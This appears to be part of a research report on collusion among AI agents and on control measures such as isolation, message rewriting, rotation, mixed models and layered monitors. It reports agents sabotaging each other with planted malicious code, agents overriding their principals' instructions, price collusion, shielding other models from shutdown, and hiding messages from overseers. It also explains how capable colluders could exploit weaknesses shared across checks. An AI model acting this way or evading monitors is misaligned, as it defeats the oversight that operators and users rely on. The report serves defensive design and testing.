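Keppo and colleagues found that several differences among sellers weakened collusion, while Lee found that mixing models did little to weaken it. These results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Keppo and colleagues varied what the sellers were trying to achieve, what they could see and how they learned. Lee used models from different developers but gave every seller the same objective and view of the market.

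Giving models different data and objectives therefore looks more promising than using models of different origin, at least for pricing. That supports the earlier suggestion of hiding identities and past verdicts in code review. The company could also reward the reviewer only for the accuracy of each verdict, so that it gains nothing from later dealings with the writer. These steps follow the logic of the pricing experiments, but those experiments didn't involve reviewers.

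The most useful difference could be one of method, where possible. A program that runs tests can't return a favour or guess what a language model would do, though it can check only what the tests cover. A test program and a language model may both be wrong about the same change, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Gradient Institute recommends combining human review and fixed rules with models whose training differs meaningfully.

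Using another developer's model is still worthwhile for catching honest mistakes, provided the company has measured how much the two models' errors overlap. Its effect on collusion is hard to predict without testing the particular combination. There is little reason to rely on a difference in size alone, since Keppo and colleagues' larger model led the smaller one. If the company can make only one change, it should probably be to what the reviewer sees and is rewarded for. The company controls both directly, but it can't control how another developer trains its model or whether the next version will resemble the writer more closely.

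## What do these measures cost in task performance?

Hiding information from a reviewing agent can make its reviews worse. If the agent that wrote the code can't explain an odd-looking function, the reviewer may reject good code or approve code it doesn't understand. Rotating agents also loses the experience they have built up, a model from another developer may be weaker, and reading the logs costs money.

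### What isolated teams lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) measured how communication between agents affects their performance. The study tested nine models on six sets of tasks; the strongest models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared a single agent with small teams that had the same total computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately, and a final step combined their answers. In others, they debated as equals or reported to a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results.

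The table gives the approximate share of tasks solved.

| Task | One agent | Isolated team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Across all the tasks, isolated teams solved 37.0%, teams with a coordinator 46.3% and debating teams 47.7%. The gap of 9 to 11 points probably overstates how much isolation reduces performance, because the final step didn't compare the isolated agents' answers or take a vote. A company that counts the votes of isolated reviewers might see a smaller drop.

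The loss in performance also depends on the task. In financial analysis, the agents could study news, company filings and business effects side by side, so even isolated teams did much better than one agent. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team split up these steps and used much of its budget on messages.

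Kim and colleagues also report that isolated teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. Those figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and don't mean that isolated teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Isolated teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks versus 53.4%).

Their most robust finding is that extra agents improve performance little once one agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. For such work, the company could give the writing to one agent instead of a team. It would lose little performance and have fewer agents that could collude, though it would still need a separate reviewer.

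Communication also adds turns to a task. Teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for isolated teams and 7.2 for a single agent. Later systems reduce this overhead by connecting agents only where it helps. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trains agents to decide when to communicate. On a test of expert knowledge, its agents used 112,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. A single agent used 97,000, and other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. *Codebook Agent* (2026) picks a communication structure for each question from a short list. It cut token use by 22% to 33% and was the most accurate method on all six of its benchmarks.

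So removing links doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But these systems remove links that the task doesn't need. An operator worried about collusion removes links that colluders could use, and the task may depend on those. Even pruning for efficiency can go wrong. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which pruning removed useful knowledge and let only a misleading interpretation through.

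### Anthropic's groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with more recent models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Isolated agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

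The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories where the isolated agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token, so isolation itself may have reduced performance only a little. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which suggests that an operator could benefit from running both.

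Coordination was much harder when the agents' work overlapped. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked in shared files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive hardly helped.

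Limits on communication would probably have reduced the performance of the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups only slightly, since those agents barely worked together. The reduction should grow as models get better at sharing work.

In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to agree on its use, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can settle on common rules, which full isolation would prevent.

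Anthropic also found sabotage when it told three copies of one model to port the same Python program, each to a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, repeatedly killed each other's processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict was settled by force or remained unresolved.

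Agents often made peace by explaining themselves in shared files or in notes attached to code changes, and then asked for a person to step in. Closing all these channels would make this harder, though Anthropic didn't test that. Negotiating ended the sabotage, but in several Mythos 5 runs it also led agents to override two principals' instructions. The agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their principals had set. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

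The pricing experiment was less encouraging for isolation, because sellers colluded even without a direct channel. Anthropic put three to eight sellers in one market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Anthropic doesn't say how high prices were in each case, so the private channel may still have led to higher prices.

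### When agents do better with less

A group of agents can have all the facts it needs and still choose wrongly. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain. Every agent reads a chart that suggests a heart attack. Three agents each have one more test result, and only the three results together point to a tear in the main artery. When Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four agents, groups running most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, and groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

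Siboni and colleagues made such groups more accurate by restricting their messages. Normally, each agent reads what the others wrote, including their reasoning and answers. In the restricted groups, a program identifies the evidence a message mentions and forwards only the original sentences, and only to agents that don't have them. Accuracy rose by 39 to 77 percentage points across three benchmarks, and the groups used 10% to 46% fewer tokens. When the researchers allowed agents to share reasoning and answers again, accuracy fell from 88% to 44% with one model and to 54% with another.

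This is close to a strict form of canonicalisation, though the sender's choice of evidence could still carry a hidden signal. The experiment did not test colluding agents, and its tasks were designed so that the shared evidence would mislead. The results may not carry over to coding and planning, where agents often need each other's intermediate results. Still, the experiment supports giving the code reviewer the original test log instead of the writer's account of it.

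### Rewriting and fixed fields

The effect of rewriting on accuracy depends on what the rewriter works from. In the same experiment, a neutral paraphrase of the original evidence lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. When a model instead extracted claims from the agents' messages, accuracy fell by 23 to 58 points. When it summarised the messages at the same length, the groups were right only 2% to 9% of the time. Paraphrasing seems fairly safe when the model has the original evidence, and much less safe when it has to work out what mattered in another agent's message.

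Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, rewrote the instruction files that agents use for particular jobs. They tested 40 tasks from eight fields, including software engineering and finance, with an agent built on GPT-5.4 mini:

| Instructions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 42.5% |
| Shortened by a program that keeps some of the original sentences | 44.2% |
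| Rewritten by a model as plain text | 37.5% |
| Rewritten by a model under fixed headings | 29.2% |
| None | 26.7% |

Rewriting under fixed headings removed most of the benefit of having instructions. However, the 95% interval for the 13-point drop runs from 4 to 23 points, and the drop isn't statistically significant after Xu and Wu correct for multiple comparisons. Messages between agents are usually much shorter than these files, so there is less information for a rewriter to leave out.

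Filling in a form can make an agent reason worse. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models solve hard mathematics problems either in free text or inside a detailed form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the form, largely because it ran out of space before it finished. On harder competition problems, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only 7 answers in 133.

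Fan recovered about 80% to 87% of the performance loss in two weaker models by letting them reason freely before filling in the form. The company can do the same without widening the channel by having the writer work out its explanation privately and showing the reviewer only the finished form.

Using software to force a model to produce valid output can reduce accuracy more than asking for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this with JSON, a common format with labelled fields. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with one model and 25.3 with another. The company could instead ask for the form and have a program return invalid notes for correction. Fixed fields may even help with some code tasks. *Less Is More* (2026) argues that filling in a known form is easier for models than writing in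 a specialised language for searching code.

Nobody seems to have measured what a reviewer loses when a model paraphrases comments on code or reports of figures. Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence about figures. In teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents, rounding and conversion mistakes passed from agent to agent, and numerical errors were more common than with one agent. Teams with a coordinator but no direct contact had fewer, because the coordinator checked the results. Until someone tests the effect of paraphrasing, it would be sensible for a program to copy code and numbers exactly and for a model to reword only the surrounding prose.

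### Lost experience and less suitable agents

Rotation and memory resets take away what an agent has learned about a project, and the size of this loss is also unmeasured. Xu and Wu's results suggest that losing good written instructions substantially lowers performance, since success fell from 42.5% to 26.7% without them. But people wrote those instructions, and Xu and Wu cite an earlier finding that instructions written by the models themselves brought no average benefit. If the same is true of a reviewer's notes, the company could delete them with little loss in performance and keep the documents that people wrote.

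Assigning reviewers at random makes matches less suitable only when the reviewers differ. The peer-review conference assigned reviewers partly at random and still kept about nine-tenths of its match quality. Agents may differ more in future. Anthropic's bug-hunting agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and assigning their work at random would waste some of that specialisation.

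Using different models lowers performance mainly when one of them is weaker. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, but with debate they scored 2.0 points higher. Price can matter as much as ability. Xu and Wu's agent solved 64.2% of tasks on the larger GPT-5.5, but each task cost 6.5 times as much. A somewhat weaker reviewer can still let fewer holes through if its mistakes differ enough from the writer's, as the earlier example of planted holes showed.

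### The cost of reading the logs

Storing messages costs much less than having people read them. The detector described earlier would raise 1,044 alarms in 100,000 interactions, and 45 of them would be correct. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each alarm, the work would take 174 hours and cost $10,440, or about 10 cents per interaction and $232 for each real case found. Reviewing every interaction for ten minutes would cost $10 per interaction, about a hundred times as much.

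People also check less carefully when they have too much to check. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, call this approval fatigue. A single operation by five agents can produce five requests for approval, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of them may start to approve without looking. The check would then take up the reviewer's time but prevent very little. Nguyen and colleagues base this argument on an analysis of possible threats and don't measure how quickly the fatigue sets in.

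A complete log also creates a privacy risk. It stores all the customer data, source code and passwords that agents handled in a single place, where a thief or a careless employee can find them. A company can limit this risk by restricting access and deleting old entries, but deletion may remove messages that an investigator later needs.

### When does a measure pay for itself?

Suppose a measure costs $0.40 per task and reduces undetected bad approvals from 0.2% to 0.05%. These numbers are invented. The measure prevents 0.15 bad approvals per 100 tasks, so it pays for itself if one bad approval costs more than

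$0.40 / 0.0015 ≈ $267.

If a bad approval leads to a misaligned button that costs $50 to fix, the measure saves 7.5 cents per task and isn't worth its price. If it leads to a leak that costs $1 million, the measure saves $1,500 per task.

The result is just as sensitive to how common collusion is, and there seems to be no reliable estimate for agents in ordinary use. Suppose all the bad approvals come from collusion and the measure always prevents three-quarters of them:

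| Bad approvals without the measure | The measure pays if one costs more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | $27 |
| 0.2% | $267 |
| 0.02% | $2,667 |
| 0.002% | $26,667 |

A company that doesn't know the rate can average the possible rates, weighting each by how likely it thinks that rate is. If it considers 0.2% and 0.002% equally likely, the average is 0.101% and the threshold is $528. That is only about twice the threshold for 0.2%, because the higher rate accounts for nearly all the expected harm. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate is 0.2% and a 90% chance that its agents never collude, the threshold is $2,667.

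Lost performance can easily matter more than the direct cost. Suppose each completed task is worth $20 to the company. If the measure makes agents fail on one more task in a hundred, it costs another $0.20 per task, and the threshold rises from $267 to $400. If success falls by 13 points, as it did with Xu and Wu's fixed headings, the total cost rises to $3.00 per task and the threshold to $2,000.

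The company can often do better by using an expensive measure selectively. Suppose a bad approval costs $10,000 in the 5% of changes that affect payments or logins, and $100 in all others. Using the measure on every change gains an average of $0.49 per task after its cost. Using it only on the risky 5% raises that average to $0.73, because the measure costs more than it saves on the other changes. This works only if the agents can't present a risky change as an ordinary one, so a program should sort the changes by the files they affect.

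### Which measures suit routine work?

Some measures are cheap enough to use on nearly every task. Programs can cheaply log messages, put fields in a standard order and pick a reviewer at random from a pool of copies. Hiding the writer's identity and the reviewer's past verdicts should also cost little. Isolating two reviewers from each other is also cheap if the company already pays for both.

Human review of every change, a second review by another developer's model and a full memory reset after each task make more sense for steps where one mistake could do serious damage. So does having a model rewrite explanations, unless tests show that the reviewer understands the rewritten versions just as well. Full isolation can be routine for agents working on separate tasks, but when agents need one another's results, it also makes more sense for these high-stakes steps.

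A company can estimate these costs by running similar tasks with and without a measure, but small tests are imprecise. If agents succeed about 87% of the time, 200 tasks in each group would show the difference only to within about 7 percentage points. Narrowing this to 1 point would take nearly 9,000 tasks per group. At $20 per task, a 1-point loss comes to $0.20 per task, half of the $0.40 the measure costs, so a loss too small for most of these studies to detect could decide whether the measure is worth using.

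## How could capable colluders still get round the measures?

In most of these experiments, the reward or the market made collusion easy, so the agents needed little ingenuity. Agents that are better at predicting each other might collude with much less help from their surroundings. The main dispute about such agents is whether any arrangement can keep them from cooperating.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

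Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2022 essay that collusion among highly capable AI systems is fragile and that designers can choose conditions that disrupt it, and he restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He was responding to a common view that superintelligent systems set to check one another would inevitably collude against people. If so, the checks would be useless, and people could use such systems safely only if they could trust each one.

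Drexler lists six conditions that help colluders and six that hinder them:

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| Collusion works even if some agents refuse | Collusion fails unless every agent joins |
| Similar agents | Agents with different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Communication through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
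| Agents know all this about their situation | Agents lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He thinks that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. A designer who wants reliable answers will have different systems compete to propose and criticise plans, and any critic might expose collusion. The systems can be fixed models that remember nothing of earlier problems. They also don't need a shared clock, and without one they can't easily coordinate their timing. In the 2025 version, people choose between the plans, and specialised systems carry them out and monitor the results.

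Each of the first two conditions depends on the other. One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough allies. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Who is right depends on how many colluders a plot needs. Suppose each agent independently has a 10% chance of being willing to collude. If a plot needs only two colluders, the chance of finding them is 1% in a group of two and 61% in a group of twenty. If it needs all twenty agents, collusion is practically impossible.

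The code-review company could therefore let any single reviewer block a change. If each of five reviewers would collude half the time, all five would collude in 3% of cases, but a majority would collude in 50%. But this would also block more sound changes. If each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, at least one of five will reject a sound change 23% of the time, whereas a majority almost never will.

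Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. A critic found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing an approach need to know how likely it is to work. Drexler agreed that such considerations matter. The company also needs to know whether its own arrangement prevents collusion.

### Copies, pure reasoning and the internet

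Copies of one model may cooperate without trusting each other. An agent that expects its copy to decide exactly as it does can cooperate and expect the same in return, even without a promise or any prospect of meeting again. The critic who raised this objection knew of no way to make an agent treat its copy as a stranger.

Drexler conceded that designers may have to count many copies as one source of information, so approvals from ten copies would count as one. But he thought some constraints still work on copies. Limited communication keeps them from coordinating on anything they didn't all know beforehand. An operator can also restart a copy from a saved state many times and see what it does under different conditions.

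Such replays could deter an agent that can't tell them from real work. If the operator runs nine replays for every real task, a bad act has a 90% chance of happening in a replay. By the earlier condition for deterrence, misbehaving is no longer worthwhile once the loss from being caught exceeds a ninth of the gain from succeeding. But the operator has to recognise the bad act, and a more capable agent may be better at spotting a replay.

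Another critic imagined twenty systems much smarter than people, which would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. The critic thought it hubris to expect a setup designed by people to make them choose the worse outcome. Each system could model how the others reason, then cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same.

Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that a general appeal to the systems' intelligence isn't one. He argued that systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer that some of the others were judges and competitors with different knowledge, and would see that collusion was risky. The critic didn't expect a proof, and accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems could do enough to protect the world before stronger ones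 arrived. Drexler thought they could, for example by designing and testing defences.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the systems could gain by cooperating. Some participants argued that systems with unrelated goals are natural rivals. Others pointed out that rivals can still share an enemy. Suppose people will shut down two systems unless the systems cooperate. Each system values getting its way at 1 and any other outcome, including shutdown, at 0. If cooperating gives each an even chance of getting its way, it is worth 0.5 to both, so they have a reason to collude. That reason would disappear only if their interests were exactly opposed, so that whenever one system gained 1, the other lost 1. Cooperating would then give each an even chance of gaining or losing 1, which is worth 0, the same as shutdown.

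The company can imitate exact opposition by giving the reviewer a point for each hole it finds and taking a point from the writer. No deal about the holes can then earn both of them more points. But the agents may have goals besides earning points. In the experiment Kahn describes, the models that protected others from shutdown gained nothing by it.

Critics also doubted that anyone can constrain communication between models that work over the internet, where operators will want to use many of them. Drexler answered that this disables only one of his six mechanisms, for some channels, and only if security is flawed. The Hugging Face incident lends the objection some support, because OpenAI failed to separate agents even within its own test. One of these critics also noted that language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. That could help them coordinate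 without communicating, as models did in experiments by Aharon and colleagues. Drexler replied that shared knowledge, too, weakens only one mechanism. Both replies hold only if the other mechanisms still work when one fails.

One sympathetic reader found the argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups but not for two unconstrained systems, where they expected collusion to become almost certain as capability rises. The company's single writer and single reviewer are close to that case, so it has more reason to worry than an operator with many different checkers.

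### What each measure leaves untouched

Each of the six measures removes or weakens some of the needs of collusion and leaves others in place.

| Measure | What colluders can still have |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A way to coordinate, through similar reasoning or an environment they have to share |
| Limits on communication | A way to coordinate on a plan they already have in common, which takes only a few bits |
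| Logging and rewriting of messages | A way to coordinate through the choice of what to say, and a low chance of detection if nobody acts on the log |
| Random partner matching | A trustworthy partner, if most of the pool would collude |
| Rotation of overseers | The shared gain, which can teach the next pair to collude |
| Different models in different roles | A shared gain, a prospect of future dealings and ordinary messages |

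Copies with a common goal are the hardest case. Isolation, narrow channels, random matching and rotation could all fail against them because they can predict each other and have no reason to betray each other. Using a different model addresses that problem directly, and the damage might still show up in a log.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

Combining measures so that each catches what the others miss works less well if they share a weakness. Four measures that each miss 20% of collusion attempts would together miss 0.2⁴ = 0.16% if they failed independently. But if one shared weakness defeats all four in 10% of attempts, together they miss at least 10%, however well they do on the rest.

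If γ is the share of attempts that defeat every layer at once, and each of *n* layers otherwise misses independently with probability *q*, the combined miss rate is

γ + (1 − γ)*q*ⁿ

Each layer in the following table still misses 20% of attempts overall.

| Number of layers | Attempts that exploit a shared weakness | Attempts missed by every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.1% |
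| 4 | 10% | 10.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.00% |

Going from four layers to ten barely helps when the shared weakness is large. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework for generative AI, includes a proof that added layers can't bring the guaranteed miss rate below the part caused by the shared weakness, so the operator has to reduce that weakness itself. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

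In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks that approve or block an agent's proposed actions miss the same ones. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their mistakes were independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent mistakes.

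To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do as well as the pair does:

ln(combined miss rate) / ln(average miss rate of one layer)

Using the geometric mean as the average, the two judges counted as ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3 layers. All four judges together counted as fewer than two layers, and a judge from another developer added little. Pairs of one judge and the rules counted as about 1.8 to 2.1 layers.

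A layer's accuracy when used alone also didn't predict how much it would add to the other layers. Extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A layer can also be ineffective even if its mistakes differ from those of other layers. On one set of unfamiliar cases, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions, though Yang found no clear link between their mistakes and the judges'. The data were too limited to establish that the mistakes were independent.

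These were mostly honest mistakes on a fixed set of cases, whereas capable colluders can choose when to act. If four layers have a combined miss rate of 0.16%, colluders that try at random succeed about once in 625 attempts and will probably be caught long before that. If they can work out in advance which attempts will get through, they may succeed the first time. A miss rate measured on random attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often colluders that understand the system will succeed. Keeping the details of the checks from the agents should help, as long as the agents can't infer them.

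### Plausible shared weaknesses

The code-review company could easily have several weaknesses that affect many measures at once:

- **One model in several roles.** If the writer, the reviewer and the monitor are copies, one blind spot or one willingness to cooperate affects them all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that using one family of models to write, defend and test software can leave defects that no stage is well placed to see.
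- **One specification.** Different models can misread the same unclear instruction in the same way.
- **One operator.** The same team may set the permissions, choose the reviewers and maintain the filters. A single mistaken setting could then weaken several measures.
- **One log.** Detectors, audits and alarm counts may all rely on the same record. If it leaves out an event, none of them will notice the event.

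Agents working from the same specification can fail together even without colluding. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people write the same program independently. Coding agents built on many different models produced 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

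Combining versions still helped a lot. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. So an extra layer is often worth including, even though correlated failures make it less effective.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests that barriers are less likely to fail together if they measure different things and use different technologies, signal paths and power sources. The company could apply this by having a language model read the code and an ordinary program run it. A second team could control the monitor, and an investigator could look for the effects of a bad change in customers' complaints as well as in the log.

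### Would today's tests hold for stronger models?

A test can find no collusion because the measure works, because the agents are unwilling to collude or because they don't know how. Only the first explanation gives an operator reason to trust the measure with a more capable model. To show that the measure prevents collusion, the test needs a comparison in which the same agents collude successfully without it.

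More capable models seem better at some of the skills collusion needs. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at hiding messages from its overseer, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents were better than its older models at negotiating a truce. The same negotiating skill could help agents strike a bargain against their principals, though a truce isn't itself collusion. Correlated errors may also increase with capability, as Goel and colleagues found for earlier models.

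Stronger models can also make better overseers, so the gap between overseer and agent may matter more than the agent's ability alone. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that training on AI feedback works when the model giving feedback is much weaker than the model being trained. They also say that some safety techniques work only up to a certain level of capability. A sudden jump between model generations could take an agent past that level before anyone had tested the technique on such a capable agent.

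An operator can prepare for this by testing a measure against colluders that are stronger than its overseer. For example, the operator could have last year's model oversee this year's. It could also tell the colluders how the measures work and reward them for getting past the whole system. Testing several generations would show whether the protection weakens as models improve. If a measure stops 95%, 85% and then 70% of attempts by three successive generations, the operator shouldn't count on it to stop 70% by the fourth.

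Even this kind of test can mislead if agents behave differently when they think they are being tested. Dung and Mai discuss the possibility that a capable model pretends to share its developers' goals until they can no longer stop it. All tests that rely on agents' ordinary behaviour could then fail for the same reason. Instructing or training agents to collude reduces that problem, because the test no longer depends on their intentions. But such a test can't show how often agents would choose to collude, and an agent might still hold back its full ability.

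The test also has to cover enough attempts. If an operator sees no successful collusion in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 0.16%, the operator needs about 1,900 attempts without a success. The operator has to count the attempts that get past all the layers together, because multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would again assume that the layers fail independently.

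A judge's miss rate depends on what counts as a catch, so that has to be decided beforehand. In Yang's study, one judge often referred an action to a person instead of blocking it. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews the referred actions and stops the harmful ones.

Finally, the operator needs to know which model it tested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of judgements, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. Updates can also change a checker's behaviour in either direction. On the same cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4% of harmful actions and flagged 20% of harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 17% and flagged 1%. An operator that replaced the first with the second would get far fewer false alarms but would have to rely much more on its other layers to catch harmful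 actions. Operators should therefore repeat the combined test before using any new version, even if only the overseer has changed.
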